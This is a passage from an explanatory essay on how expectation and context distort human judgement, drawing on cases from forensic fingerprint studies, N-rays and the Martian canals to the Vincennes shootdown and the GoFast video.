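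Even if the information had no effect, four or more of the six changes would fall among the biased judgements about a third of the time. The results are therefore consistent with the information doubling the rate of changed decisions or having no effect. An experiment would need about 240 judgements in each condition, ten times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 17%.

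The rate at which examiners contradict their own earlier judgements, even without added information, is better established. In *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, Dror and Rosenthal (2008) reanalysed six examiners' repeated judgements and found 89% consistency when no information was added. Ulery and colleagues found the same figure in a much larger sample.

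### When experts become more cautious

Misleading information does not always push experts towards the suggested answer. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked 43 fingerprint specialists to judge the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally known expert working on a real case, 12 saw conclusions from an unnamed but competent examiner, and 15 saw none. The researchers also tested 86 medical students under the same three conditions.

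Experts who saw someone else's conclusions became reluctant to declare a match. They gave fewer definite answers than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. The 28 experts in the two biased groups made four errors, about one for every seven experts, while the students made 46, at least one for every two students.

If the experts had ignored the information, they would have answered in the same way as the control group. They seem instead to have raised their criterion for a definite answer, without moving towards the suggested one. This caution can also cause errors, since an examiner who avoids definite answers will miss some true matches. The setting may also explain why the results differ from those of Dror and colleagues, whose examiners thought they were doing ordinary work. Specialists who suspect that an exercise is a test have a reason to be careful.

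Fingerprint examiners already use a strict criterion for declaring a match. In Ulery and colleagues' first round of tests, the 72 examiners identified about 31% of the pairs that came from the same finger and wrongly identified 3 of the 2,066 that did not. If every other answer counts as a "no", d′ (discrimination) is about 2.5 and c (criterion) is about 1.7. Expertise in this field therefore combines good discrimination with a strong reluctance to declare a match. That reluctance also produces many misses, and about 85% of the examiners in the full study wrongly excluded at least one true match.

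Two other experiments with professionals more closely resemble the Mayfield error. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether latent prints were good enough to use. The examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the latent print beside a known print that didn't match it, even if the latent print was highly unsuitable. Seeing a clear print can apparently make an unclear one look more informative than it is.

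The other experiment concerned database searches. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which researchers shuffled the computer's list of candidate prints before giving it to examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to identify it as the match, whether or not it was. Because the order was random, ordinary inconsistency can't explain why the errors favoured the top of the list, so this study is stronger evidence of bias than the two small experiments from 2006.

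Researchers have rarely compared the susceptibility of experts and novices directly. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the only study to do so found that misleading information had the same effect on experienced crime scene investigators as on students at a mock crime scene. But Langenburg and colleagues had made such a comparison ten years earlier and found a stronger effect in novices. The results may differ because interpreting a whole scene leaves more room for background information to influence judgment than comparing two prints does.

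### Other fields

Similar effects appear in forensic disciplines other than fingerprint analysis. Stewart and Kukucka report that DNA analysts reached different opinions about the same mixture of several people's DNA when they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. A 2019 review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025). That is only about two studies per discipline, and a count of positive findings doesn't show how large the effects are.

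Two experiments from 2025 studied bias in face recognition, but both tested lay people online, so neither can show how professionals would behave. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly gave each candidate a record of similar crimes, a prison term that covered the date of the crime, or military service. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with the criminal record, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two.

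In the other task, the researchers gave the candidates random confidence scores from the program. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they were no more likely to pick him. The more serious error in both tasks was picking anyone at all, which 57% of participants did in the first and 74% in the second. The study had no condition without the added details, so the details may have changed only which innocent person participants accused.

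Curley and colleagues did include such a condition. They showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, then a photograph, and asked whether it showed the same person. Before each photograph, participants read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional face recognition ability, had judged it a match, had judged it a non-match, or had not seen it. These statements were unrelated to whether the photograph matched. The next table converts the average scores into hits and false alarms.

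| Statement | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recogniser said "match" | 84% | 25% | 1.7 | −0.14 |
| Super-recogniser had not seen it | 82% | 21% | 1.7 | −0.07 |
| Super-recogniser said "no match" | 76% | 17% | 1.7 | 0.14 |

The supposed expert's statement changed participants' criterion but left their sensitivity almost unchanged. The criterion differed by 0.28 between "match" and "no match" statements. An ideal observer with the same d′ would shift that much if the prior odds of a match became about 1.6 times as high. Participants therefore gave the statement only a little weight, and they should have given it more if the expert had been real and reliable.

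Curley and colleagues suggest that skill at face recognition does not protect against bias, but their evidence is weak. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, and scores on the skill test did not predict accuracy in the experiment.

Radiologists, too, can overlook what they do not expect. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people given the same task noticed it either. The radiologists were much better at finding nodules, so their training helped them find what they were looking for but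 hardly helped them notice something unexpected in the same image. The experiment did not test whether misleading information would make radiologists report nodules that are not there.

### Difficult records

Context should have the greatest effect when the evidence is close to the observer's decision threshold, because a small shift in that threshold reverses the answer for a borderline print but not for a clear one. Most of the evidence fits this. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, experts changed their decisions most often on difficult pairs. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which background information affected judgments of distorted bite marks more than clear ones, and of inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones.

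Curley and colleagues found no such difference between sharp and blurry videos. Their blurry videos may not have been hard enough to test the idea, because accuracy fell only from 82% to 78%.

Even a small shift could matter for experts, because their false identifications are so rare. If background information lowered the criterion of Ulery and colleagues' examiners by 0.28, the difference Curley and colleagues found in lay people, then under the standard model hits would rise from 31% to about 42%, and false identifications from 0.15% to about 0.35%. The examiners would still be right nearly every time they declared a match in a test like this one, but they would make more than twice as many false identifications, which can put an innocent person in jail. The estimate is rough because it depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where real judgements may not follow the model.

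Examiners can partly tell when they are at risk. In Ulery and colleagues' study, another examiner agreed with 85% of the identifications the first had rated easy or moderate, but with only 55% of those rated difficult. Laboratories could use examiners' difficulty ratings to decide which readings most need an independent check.

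## What went wrong when scientists measured at the limit of detection?

Scientists who worked at the limit of detection went wrong in two ways. Some reported the result they expected, and kept reporting it after a visitor had secretly changed or removed its supposed cause. Others accurately described what they saw, but their eyes had merged details too small to see clearly into lines that did not exist. In both cases the eye was the detector, so whatever the observer wrote down was already an interpretation. There was no original data to recheck, whereas a fingerprint examiner can look at the same mark again years later.

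### Counting flashes in the dark

In April 1929 Bergen Davis, a physicist at Columbia University, told researchers at General Electric about an experiment he had done with A. H. Barnes. They sent alpha particles, which are helium nuclei with two positive charges, through a stream of electrons. At 590 volts the electrons moved as fast as the alpha particles, so an alpha particle might capture one and lose half its charge. A magnet deflects a particle in proportion to its charge (Webster and Rutherford, 1931, *The Capture of Electrons by α-Particles*), so a particle that had captured an electron would land on a different part of a zinc sulphide screen. Each particle made a faint flash on the screen, and an observer in a dark room counted the flashes through a microscope.

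Davis and Barnes reported that about 80% of the alpha particles captured an electron at 590 volts and at ten or twelve other voltages, all of which matched energy levels in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A change of a hundredth of a volt made the effect disappear. The audience wondered how anyone had found such narrow peaks. Searching from 330 to 900 volts in steps of a hundredth of a volt would require 57,000 settings and take almost nine years, at ten two-minute counts per setting and six hours of counting a day. Davis replied that they had calculated where the peaks should be and explored nearby. This was positive testing, and it was unlikely to expose a mistake because Barnes was counting by eye.

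Irving Langmuir, a General Electric chemist who later won the Nobel Prize, visited the experiment two days later with his colleague C. W. Hewlett. Langmuir (1968) described the visit in *Pathological Science*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 1953. After half an hour in the dark, he counted 50 or 60 flashes and Hewlett counted 70. Barnes counted 230, then about 200. Langmuir did not say how long each count lasted, but even if the visitors counted for one minute and Barnes for his usual two, doubling the visitors' counts gives only 100 to 140, still well below Barnes's.

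Barnes then looked for a peak near 325 volts. He counted 52 flashes at 325.01 volts and 48 at 325.02, so he tried 325.015, counted 107 and took this for the peak. Langmuir whispered to Hull, the assistant who controlled the voltage, to move it by a tenth of a volt, which should have made the peak disappear. Barnes did not know about the change and counted 96.

Next, Langmuir gave Hull a written sequence of trials with the voltage on or off. Barnes's counts followed the sequence, but Langmuir realized that Barnes could see Hull in the dim light. Hull sat back in his chair when the voltage was off because he had nothing to adjust. Langmuir told Hull to switch between 325 and 320 volts and to adjust both with equal care. About half of Barnes's next twelve readings were right, as expected from guessing.

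Barnes blamed gas in the tube. Davis could not believe the result and presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. In 1931, the two men reported that they could not reproduce the effect and suggested that "external suggestion or auto-suggestion" might have influenced the counts. H. C. Webster, who had not heard about Langmuir's letter to other physicists, also failed to confirm it in England. These failures are important evidence because the details of the visit come only from Langmuir. He told the story to an amused audience 24 years later, although he had kept notes and a 22-page letter from the time.

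Langmuir thought that Barnes was counting hallucinations, but there are more ordinary explanations. Flashes just outside the microscope's field of view produced a diffuse glow, which Hewlett counted and Langmuir did not. Barnes also told his visitors to ignore the bright flashes, which left him with the faint ones that were hardest to be sure of. Langmuir timed Barnes's "two-minute" counts with a stopwatch and found that they lasted anywhere from 70 to 115 seconds. At a constant rate of flashes, the longest count would include about 64% more than the shortest, so an observer who counted for longer when he expected a peak could produce a small one without misperceiving anything.

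The same method of counting flashes caused a dispute between the Radium Institute in Vienna and the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge about how alpha particles break up atoms. Kirsch and Pettersson acknowledged in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch α-Partikeln* (1927) that their Vienna results contradicted the Cambridge ones. James Chadwick, a Cambridge physicist, went to Vienna to investigate, probably in December 1927. He recalled in *Interview of James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969) that the three women who counted the flashes always knew what the experimenters were testing. Pettersson had told him that women were more reliable counters because they would not think while counting.

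Chadwick repeated the experiment without telling the people counting how much absorbing material was in the way, and their results matched those from Cambridge. His hosts suggested that the counters' eyes were tired, so he arranged another session under slightly different conditions, and the results agreed with Cambridge again. This account is Chadwick's own, and he belonged to one side of the dispute and was recalling it more than 40 years later. But the counters could hardly have adjusted their results to please him, because they did not know the conditions.

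### Rays that only some people could see

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. He believed that hot wires, bricks left in the sun and human bodies gave them off, and that they made a weak spark or a dim phosphorescent patch look slightly brighter. Blondlot's collected notes, *"N" Rays*, include instructions for making the phosphorescent screens and a chapter on how to observe them correctly. Within a year at least 30 papers had claimed to confirm the rays, although many skilled physicists could not detect them.

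According to Langmuir, Blondlot advised people not to look directly at the faint light. This is good advice for seeing in the dark, because the centre of the retina detects dim light poorly. But for the same reason, a faint patch seems to brighten and fade as the eyes move. Observers may therefore have really seen the changes they reported and linked them to whatever the experimenter was doing at the time.

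Robert Wood, an American physicist known for his work on optics, visited Nancy in September 1904 and described what he found in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprinted in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. When Wood could not see any of the effects, his hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough, so he tested whether they could see the effects.

| What Wood did | What the observers reported |
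|---|---|
| Moved his hand in and out of the rays, or held it still in their path | Changes in brightness that had nothing to do with his hand |
| Removed the prism that supposedly split the rays into a spectrum | The same bright and dark positions as before |
| Put the prism back facing left or right and asked which | A wrong answer in all three trials |
| Held a steel file, a supposed source of N-rays, behind his back and moved his arm | The same changes as when the file moved towards the screen |
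| Replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same shape | A dim clock face that still became clearer |

The most famous test used a prism. The rays supposedly passed through a slit 2 or 3 mm wide, then through an aluminium prism that spread them into a spectrum. The observer turned a screw to move a thin phosphorescent line across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat the measurements, and Blondlot reported the same pattern. Langmuir said nobody understood how Blondlot reproduced his readings to a tenth of a millimetre. Blondlot may have learned how far to turn the screw.

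Blondlot's supporters also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without. The photographs seemed not to depend on an observer's eyesight, but Wood explained in his letter how the experimenter could still bias them. The experimenter built up the two images in alternating five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand and knowing which image was which. Keeping the plate on the favoured side for an extra quarter of a second each time would give that image 5% more light. The spark's brightness also varied by about 25%, so the photographs could show a difference even if N-rays had no effect.

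Wood left convinced that the effects were imaginary. He proposed a decisive experiment in which the person exposing the plates would not know whether the screen in front of the spark blocked N-rays. The French journal *Revue Scientifique* suggested a simpler test, in which Blondlot would have to tell which of several identical sealed boxes contained tempered steel, a supposed source of the rays, and which contained lead. He refused on the grounds that the phenomena were "far too delicate", according to The Spectator (1907).

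N-ray researchers checked whether a sheet of paper was lit by moving a hand in front of it and trying to see the movement. According to Langmuir, the German physicist Ernst Pringsheim found that observers seemed to see the hand just as well when it was behind the paper, as long as they did not know where the paper was. They knew where their own hand was, and this was enough to make them think they saw it.

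### How much a few hidden trials can show

Langmuir's last test had only twelve readings and Wood's test of the prism's direction had three. To see whether such small numbers prove much, suppose that an observer who can really detect the effect is right with probability q on each trial, and that someone who cannot detect it is right half of the time. If the observer gets k of n trials right, the result is

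0.5ⁿ / [qᵏ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

times as probable if they were guessing as it is if they could detect the effect. The next table takes "about half" of Barnes's readings as exactly six.

| Test | Right answers | Compared with a 95% accurate observer | Compared with a 70% accurate observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood's prism direction | 0 of 3 | 1,000 times as probable | 4.6 times |
| Langmuir's hidden voltage | 6 of 12 | About 21,000 times | 2.8 times |

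The tests are strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. They were sufficient here because Davis and Barnes had claimed that 80% of the particles responded, and Blondlot's colleagues insisted the changes were obvious. If they had claimed a subtle effect that an observer could detect 70% of the time, a visitor would have needed many more trials to test the claim.

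### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew a network of fine straight lines on Mars, which became known as canals. The American astronomer Percival Lowell later argued that intelligent beings had built them. Other experienced astronomers could not see any lines. Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, tested whether people with no expectations would see lines where none existed.

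Evans and Maunder used classes of about 20 boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about how Mars looked through a telescope. The boys sat between 15 and 62 feet from a disc a few inches wide and copied it. They were told to draw everything they could see and be sure of, and were given no hint that there might be lines.

The disc in the first experiment had the planet's large dark areas and six small black dots, but no lines. Five boys drew canals, joining some of the dots with fine straight lines where the astronomers' maps showed canals. All five were among the six boys in the third of four rows, about 35 feet from the disc. If seating had made no difference, the chance of all five being in the same row would have been less than 1 in 800.

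The boys sat together, so they might also have copied each other, although Evans and Maunder watched them and thought the drawings were independent. Their later experiments are better evidence that distance mattered. Four of these used the same drawing of Mars, which had small irregular marks and winding, river-like streaks. The table combines the results for 55 drawings, leaving out seven boys who had moved to seats further back.

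| Approximate distance (feet) | Drawings | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.3 |

The boys who sat closest could see most of the marks as they were, and those furthest away could hardly see them. Canals were most common in between, just beyond the distance at which the details were distinct. The boys could usually see a single black dot if it was at least 40 arcseconds across (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but two neighbouring dots had to be about three times that distance apart for the boys to see them as separate. Dots large enough to see but too close together to separate therefore merged into a streak. Some marks too small to see individually also contributed to a line.

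The boys saw lines without expecting to. They did not know that anyone had seen canals on Mars, yet in one experiment all 20 boys shown a disc based on Lowell's map of the planet's dark "oases" drew lines that were not there. When the disc showed only large markings, none of the 19 boys drew any. Evans and Maunder concluded that the boys "truly" saw the lines, because the eye naturally renders marks of a different kind that way.

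Experience did affect what the boys saw later. Two boys who had drawn canals from a good viewing distance drew them again from further back in the next experiment. In the later experiments, the seven boys who moved to the back row saw many more canals than other boys had seen from there. Memory probably explains part of this, but one of the seven added a canal he had not drawn from closer up. An astronomer who had once seen the canals clearly might likewise see them again on nights when the view was too poor to show anything.

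The results also weaken the argument that the canals must exist because many astronomers drew the same ones. The boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features that were really on the disc, and the boys who drew best generally drew the most canals. People with similar eyes will merge the same dots in the same way, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The experiments had weaknesses. Maunder had proposed in 1894 that the canals were fine detail merged by the eye, and everyone who judged which pencil marks counted as canals knew his theory. The paper's final argument is also weaker than the rest. When Evans and Maunder drew real lines on a disc, ten of the eleven boys copied them easily, since people can see a line much narrower than the smallest visible dot. Evans and Maunder inferred that if Mars had such lines, every astronomer would see them. But the boys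 were looking at a steady drawing in good light, whereas the Earth's atmosphere blurs the image in a telescope and might hide a real line from some observers on some nights.

### Langmuir's six symptoms

Langmuir used the Davis–Barnes experiment, N-rays and several other cases to describe what he called pathological science, in which honest researchers mislead themselves. He listed six symptoms:

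1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and the size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of the cause.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or researchers need many measurements because the results have so little statistical significance.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
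6. The ratio of supporters to critics rises to around 50%, then falls until everyone has forgotten the effect.

He chose these symptoms by looking at failures. This can show that a symptom is common among false discoveries, but its likelihood ratio also depends on how common it is among real ones.

Cherenkov radiation is a useful comparison because its discoverer also relied on his eyes in a dark room. In the early 1930s Pavel Cherenkov, a Soviet graduate student, was studying how solutions of uranium salts glow under gamma rays when he noticed a weak blue light coming from the liquid itself. His supervisor, Sergei Vavilov, thought Cherenkov had not purified the liquids or washed the dishes properly. Cherenkova, in *About the Details of the Superlight Particle Opening*, writes that Cherenkov stood by his result, found the same glow in other pure liquids, and had other people check his important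 observations. The light came from electrons moving through the liquid faster than light does, and Cherenkov shared the 1958 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery.

| Symptom | Failed case that had it | Real discovery that also had it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect hardly depends on the cause | Ten bricks gave off no stronger N-rays than one | None of the examples here |
| Near the limit of detection | Davis–Barnes, N-rays | Cherenkov's blue light |
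| Great accuracy | Voltages to a hundredth of a volt | Wavelengths of X-rays |
| Theory that contradicts experience | Davis–Barnes electrons captured when hardly any were present | Particles that outrun light in a liquid |
| Excuses | A gassy tube, tired eyes | Vavilov's dirty dishes, though he was the sceptic |
| Support rises, then fades | N-rays | None, by definition |

The second and fourth symptoms do little to separate real effects from false ones. Someone in Langmuir's audience pointed out that they would also have fitted the theory of relativity, whose early evidence was a tiny shift in the apparent positions of stars near the sun. Needing many measurements is suspicious mainly when researchers can choose which ones to keep, as Langmuir believed Davis and Barnes had done without realising it. If someone takes 1,000 readings of pure noise and finds a reason to reject the lowest 10%,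 the average of the rest will be about 0.2 standard deviations too high, almost six times the random error in that average. Taking more readings and rejecting them in the same way makes this false effect look even more certain.

High accuracy is a warning sign only if the apparatus could not have provided it. A researcher can find the middle of a 3 mm beam to within a tenth of a millimetre by averaging enough readings. But Blondlot claimed to see separate bright and dark positions less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, which a 3 mm slit would have blurred together. In the Davis–Barnes experiment, Hull read hundredths of a volt from a scale that ran from one to a thousand.

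Excuses can also be correct, since tubes do leak and eyes do get tired, so they need to be tested. Vavilov reasonably suspected impurities, and Cherenkov answered him by testing pure liquids. Chadwick's hosts in Vienna let him repeat the experiment on another day, but Blondlot refused a test that would have been easy to arrange.

The last symptom does not help during a dispute, because nobody can know that support will fade until it does. It also fits the Davis–Barnes effect poorly, since Langmuir himself said that this effect and N-rays ended suddenly, while other cases dragged on for years.

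The first symptom is the most useful, because a real effect should usually change when its cause does. Cherenkov, in *Radiation from High-Speed Particles*, measured the angle at which the light was strongest in four liquids and found that it increased with the refractive index, n, which shows how much a liquid slows light. The theory predicts an angle θ given by

cos θ = 1/(nβ)

where β is the speed of the electron as a fraction of the speed of light in a vacuum. For electrons with β close to 1, the angle is about 41° in water (n = 1.33) and 48° in benzene (n = 1.50).

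But a match with theory is weak evidence if the observer knows what the theory predicts. The Davis–Barnes peaks matched Bohr's theory closely, but Barnes knew the voltage when he counted. The effect has to change with the cause even when the observer does not know the setting, and one such success may not be enough. In the 1930s the American physicist Fred Allison claimed to identify chemicals in extremely weak solutions by watching for tiny changes in the brightness of light passing through them. His method had most of Langmuir's symptoms, yet he correctly identified twelve numbered samples without knowing their contents, according to a 1932 chemistry paper quoted in the notes to Langmuir's talk. The chemist Wendell Latimer used the method to report a new form of hydrogen, then found that he could never repeat the result. Langmuir could not explain this. Allison may have picked up some cue,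 as Barnes did from Hull's chair, but there is no direct evidence of one.

When asked how to recognise a real discovery, Langmuir relied mostly on whether later work made the evidence clearer. The first evidence that X-rays were waves was doubtful enough to deserve an open mind, but within three or four years physicists were measuring their wavelengths precisely. He contrasted this with effects that stayed at the limit of detection however long people studied them.

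The error behind the canals of Mars would have been hard to catch with his list. In Evans and Maunder's experiments, the illusion varied predictably with distance, appeared to observers who had no theory, and was strongest in some of the most careful observers. Keeping astronomers ignorant of the expected answer would not have removed the illusion, because the Greenwich boys saw it without knowing what to expect. Correcting the error took a sensor that could resolve the details the eye had merged. Spacecraft began photographing Mars from close range in 1965, and their pictures showed no network of canals.

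## How have military and surveillance sensors been misread?

Military crews have mistaken ordinary sources for threats, then reported what they expected to the people who had to act. Crews often have only minutes to decide, and a mistake can kill people. Each member sees only part of the record and depends on what others call out. Afterward, the people who made or used the first report may have reasons to defend it.

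### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. In the dark, the crews relied on radar contacts that came and went, and on the Maddox's sonar operators, who reported more than 20 torpedoes. The ships fired and swerved for about two hours.

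Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, began to doubt the attack within hours. He told his superiors that freak weather might have affected the radar, that over-eager sonar operators might explain many of the torpedo reports, and that nobody on the Maddox had seen a boat. He recommended a full evaluation before any further action. The sonar operators had probably heard the ship's own propeller noise reflecting off its rudder during sharp turns. The ship turned sharply to avoid each reported torpedo, so one false alarm could lead to another.

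President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes against North Vietnam anyway, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force in the region. His officials relied heavily on intercepted North Vietnamese radio messages, which seemed to confirm the attack independently. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the intercepts, and one of its historians, Robert Hanyok, re-examined them in a classified study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency released in 2005. Drawing on 122 intelligence reports, he concluded that no attack had happened and that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

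The administration's main proof was a translation that combined two unrelated messages. Hanyok also found that NSA staff had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their summaries, including those that showed what the North Vietnamese were actually doing. He thought the staff wanted to support the Navy's claim, but he did not think anyone had manufactured evidence. Their selection made the intercepts look like independent confirmation of the ships' reports, although those reports had influenced which intercepts reached the White House.

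Four problems contributed to the error. Weather may have produced false radar contacts, the sonar operators misheard their own ship, and the battle two days earlier had led everyone to expect another. The selective summaries came later, when there was already an official claim to support.

Not all historians have agreed with Hanyok. The Navy's history of the war treated the evidence for a second attack as conclusive, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1964, still found it convincing when he wrote his memoirs. An article in the naval magazine Proceedings (2010) cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water and other witnesses who believed they had seen the lights of fast boats. But the destroyers were firing their own guns, and James Stockdale, another pilot at the scene, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower". The records of what the North Vietnamese boats were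 doing are better evidence than lights seen at night amid gunfire.

The NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, found Hanyok's case that the attack did not happen even more convincing than earlier ones, according to NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He disputed other parts of the study, and Hanyok (2006) defended it in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. Senior officials had tried to prevent the study's release because, according to a New York Times report quoted by History News Network, they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq.

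### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time, and its crew mistook the plane for a fighter.

The crew destroyed the plane seven minutes after first detecting it. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide after he learned of a possible threat, according to the investigation quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the ship's recorded data with what the crew had reported. The first public account, from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information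 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's account with the investigation's findings.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced the mistaken identification of the airliner partly to an operator who reported a military identification signal. The signal probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still checking that area after the airliner had left it. Another crew member, who by then believed the plane was a fighter, wrongly reported that it was descending. The radar had worked, so the error arose in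 how the crew interpreted and reported its data. The investigators called the mistaken report of a descent "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew member had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected. Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

The report that Flight 655 was descending may instead have come from a mix-up of track numbers, which the ship's computer assigned to each aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a study of the investigation's data, considers whether the numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft were switched. If they were, someone who typed in the old number could have correctly read out the altitude of the wrong plane. The crew's belief in an attack would then explain why nobody questioned the report, but not where it came from.

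A low criterion might explain why the captain fired, but it cannot turn a climbing plane into a descending one. It is also doubtful that the criterion should have been low. An Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark in the Gulf the year before. Suppose, for illustration, that holding fire against a real attacker would cost 37 lives, that firing on an airliner would cost 290, and that all lives count equally. Firing is then the better choice only if the odds of an attack exceed

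290/37 = 7.8 to 1

or a probability of about 89%. If a hit would sink the ship and kill 400 people, the threshold falls to about 42%. Either way, whether the plane was climbing or descending mattered a great deal to the decision.

The Pentagon used recorded data to correct the main errors in its account within seven weeks. But it blamed Iran's actions for the tragedy and cleared the crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The defence secretary withdrew an administrative censure that a senior commander had approved, according to a memorandum released by the U.S. Department of Defense.

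### Submarines off Sweden

In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base. The biologist Magnus Wahlberg, who was 13 at the time, told Radiolab (2021) that the government was completely unprepared and that the navy then received a lot of money to become more vigilant. The navy listened for submarines with hydrophones (underwater microphones), and through the 1980s and early 1990s its recordings seemed to show regular intrusions.

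One suspicious noise sounded like a propeller, but in the mid-1990s it turned out to be swimming mink, according to Herripedia, a website about herring. Another was a series of pops and hisses, like frying bacon. In 1996 the navy asked Wahlberg and another biologist, Håkan Westerberg, to investigate, possibly because the suspected intrusions had continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. That persistence resembles the first of Langmuir's symptoms, an effect that hardly depends on its supposed cause.

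The second sound came from herring. A herring's swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that helps it float, connects to an opening near its anus, and the fish often releases gas when it is frightened or changes depth, as Wahlberg (2003) describes in *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release*. Wahlberg squeezed a shop-bought herring and recorded a sound that matched the navy's, according to IFLScience's *For 15 years Sweden thought enemy submarines were invading its territory*. The size of a shoal explains why the sound could last so long.

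The hydrophones recorded real sounds accurately, but the listeners attributed them to the wrong source, so the error was neither a sensor artefact nor pareidolia in pure noise. The listeners had good reason to expect submarines after 1981, but apparently did not consider fish. Herring and mink explain only some of the recordings. IFLScience wrongly claims that Sweden has had no reports of intruders since then. The navy was hunting a suspected Russian mini-submarine in 2014, when The Conversation's *How to find a submarine* appeared.

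Researchers still dispute recordings from a submarine hunt in 1982. According to an account published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), someone on one tape reports a "probable submarine" at 17:50, and ten minutes later the sonar operator calls it a "certain submarine". The tape begins with almost ten minutes of sound that supposedly started at 16:30, so either about 70 minutes are missing or the stated time is wrong. Some argued that a three-bladed propeller heard on a tape from the hunt could not belong to a Soviet submarine, because those had at least five blades. In 2008 the Swedish defence authorities concluded that the propeller sound probably came from a small surface ship, the Amalia.

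### How GoFast turned a slow object into a fast one

The "GoFast" video shows how a moving camera can mislead viewers even when its readings are correct. A US Navy fighter crew recorded it with an infrared camera off Florida in January 2015. In the video, a small round object appears to race across the surface of the sea. The name also primes new viewers to see a fast object, much as the suggested phrases primed participants in Fraser's experiments.

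The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates unexplained sightings for the Pentagon, worked out the object's height and speed in AARO's *"Go Fast" Case Resolution* (2025). At one moment the display showed the aircraft at 7,620 metres, the camera pointing 29° downwards and the object 4.0 nautical miles (7,408 metres) away. The object was therefore

7,408 × sin 29° = 3,591 metres

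below the aircraft, at a height of about 4,030 metres (13,200 feet), nowhere near the sea.

Calculating the object's speed requires a second position. The camera initially pointed 49° to the left, which puts the object 4,251 metres ahead of the aircraft and 4,890 metres to its left. Thirteen seconds later, the range was 3.4 nautical miles and the camera pointed 35° down and 57° left. AARO calculated from the aircraft's speed and 14° bank that it had travelled 2,461 metres forward and 207 metres left in a gentle turn during that time. Measured from the aircraft's starting point, the object was then 4,510 metres ahead and 4,941 metres to the left. It had moved only about 265 metres in 13 seconds, or 20 metres per second (45 mph).

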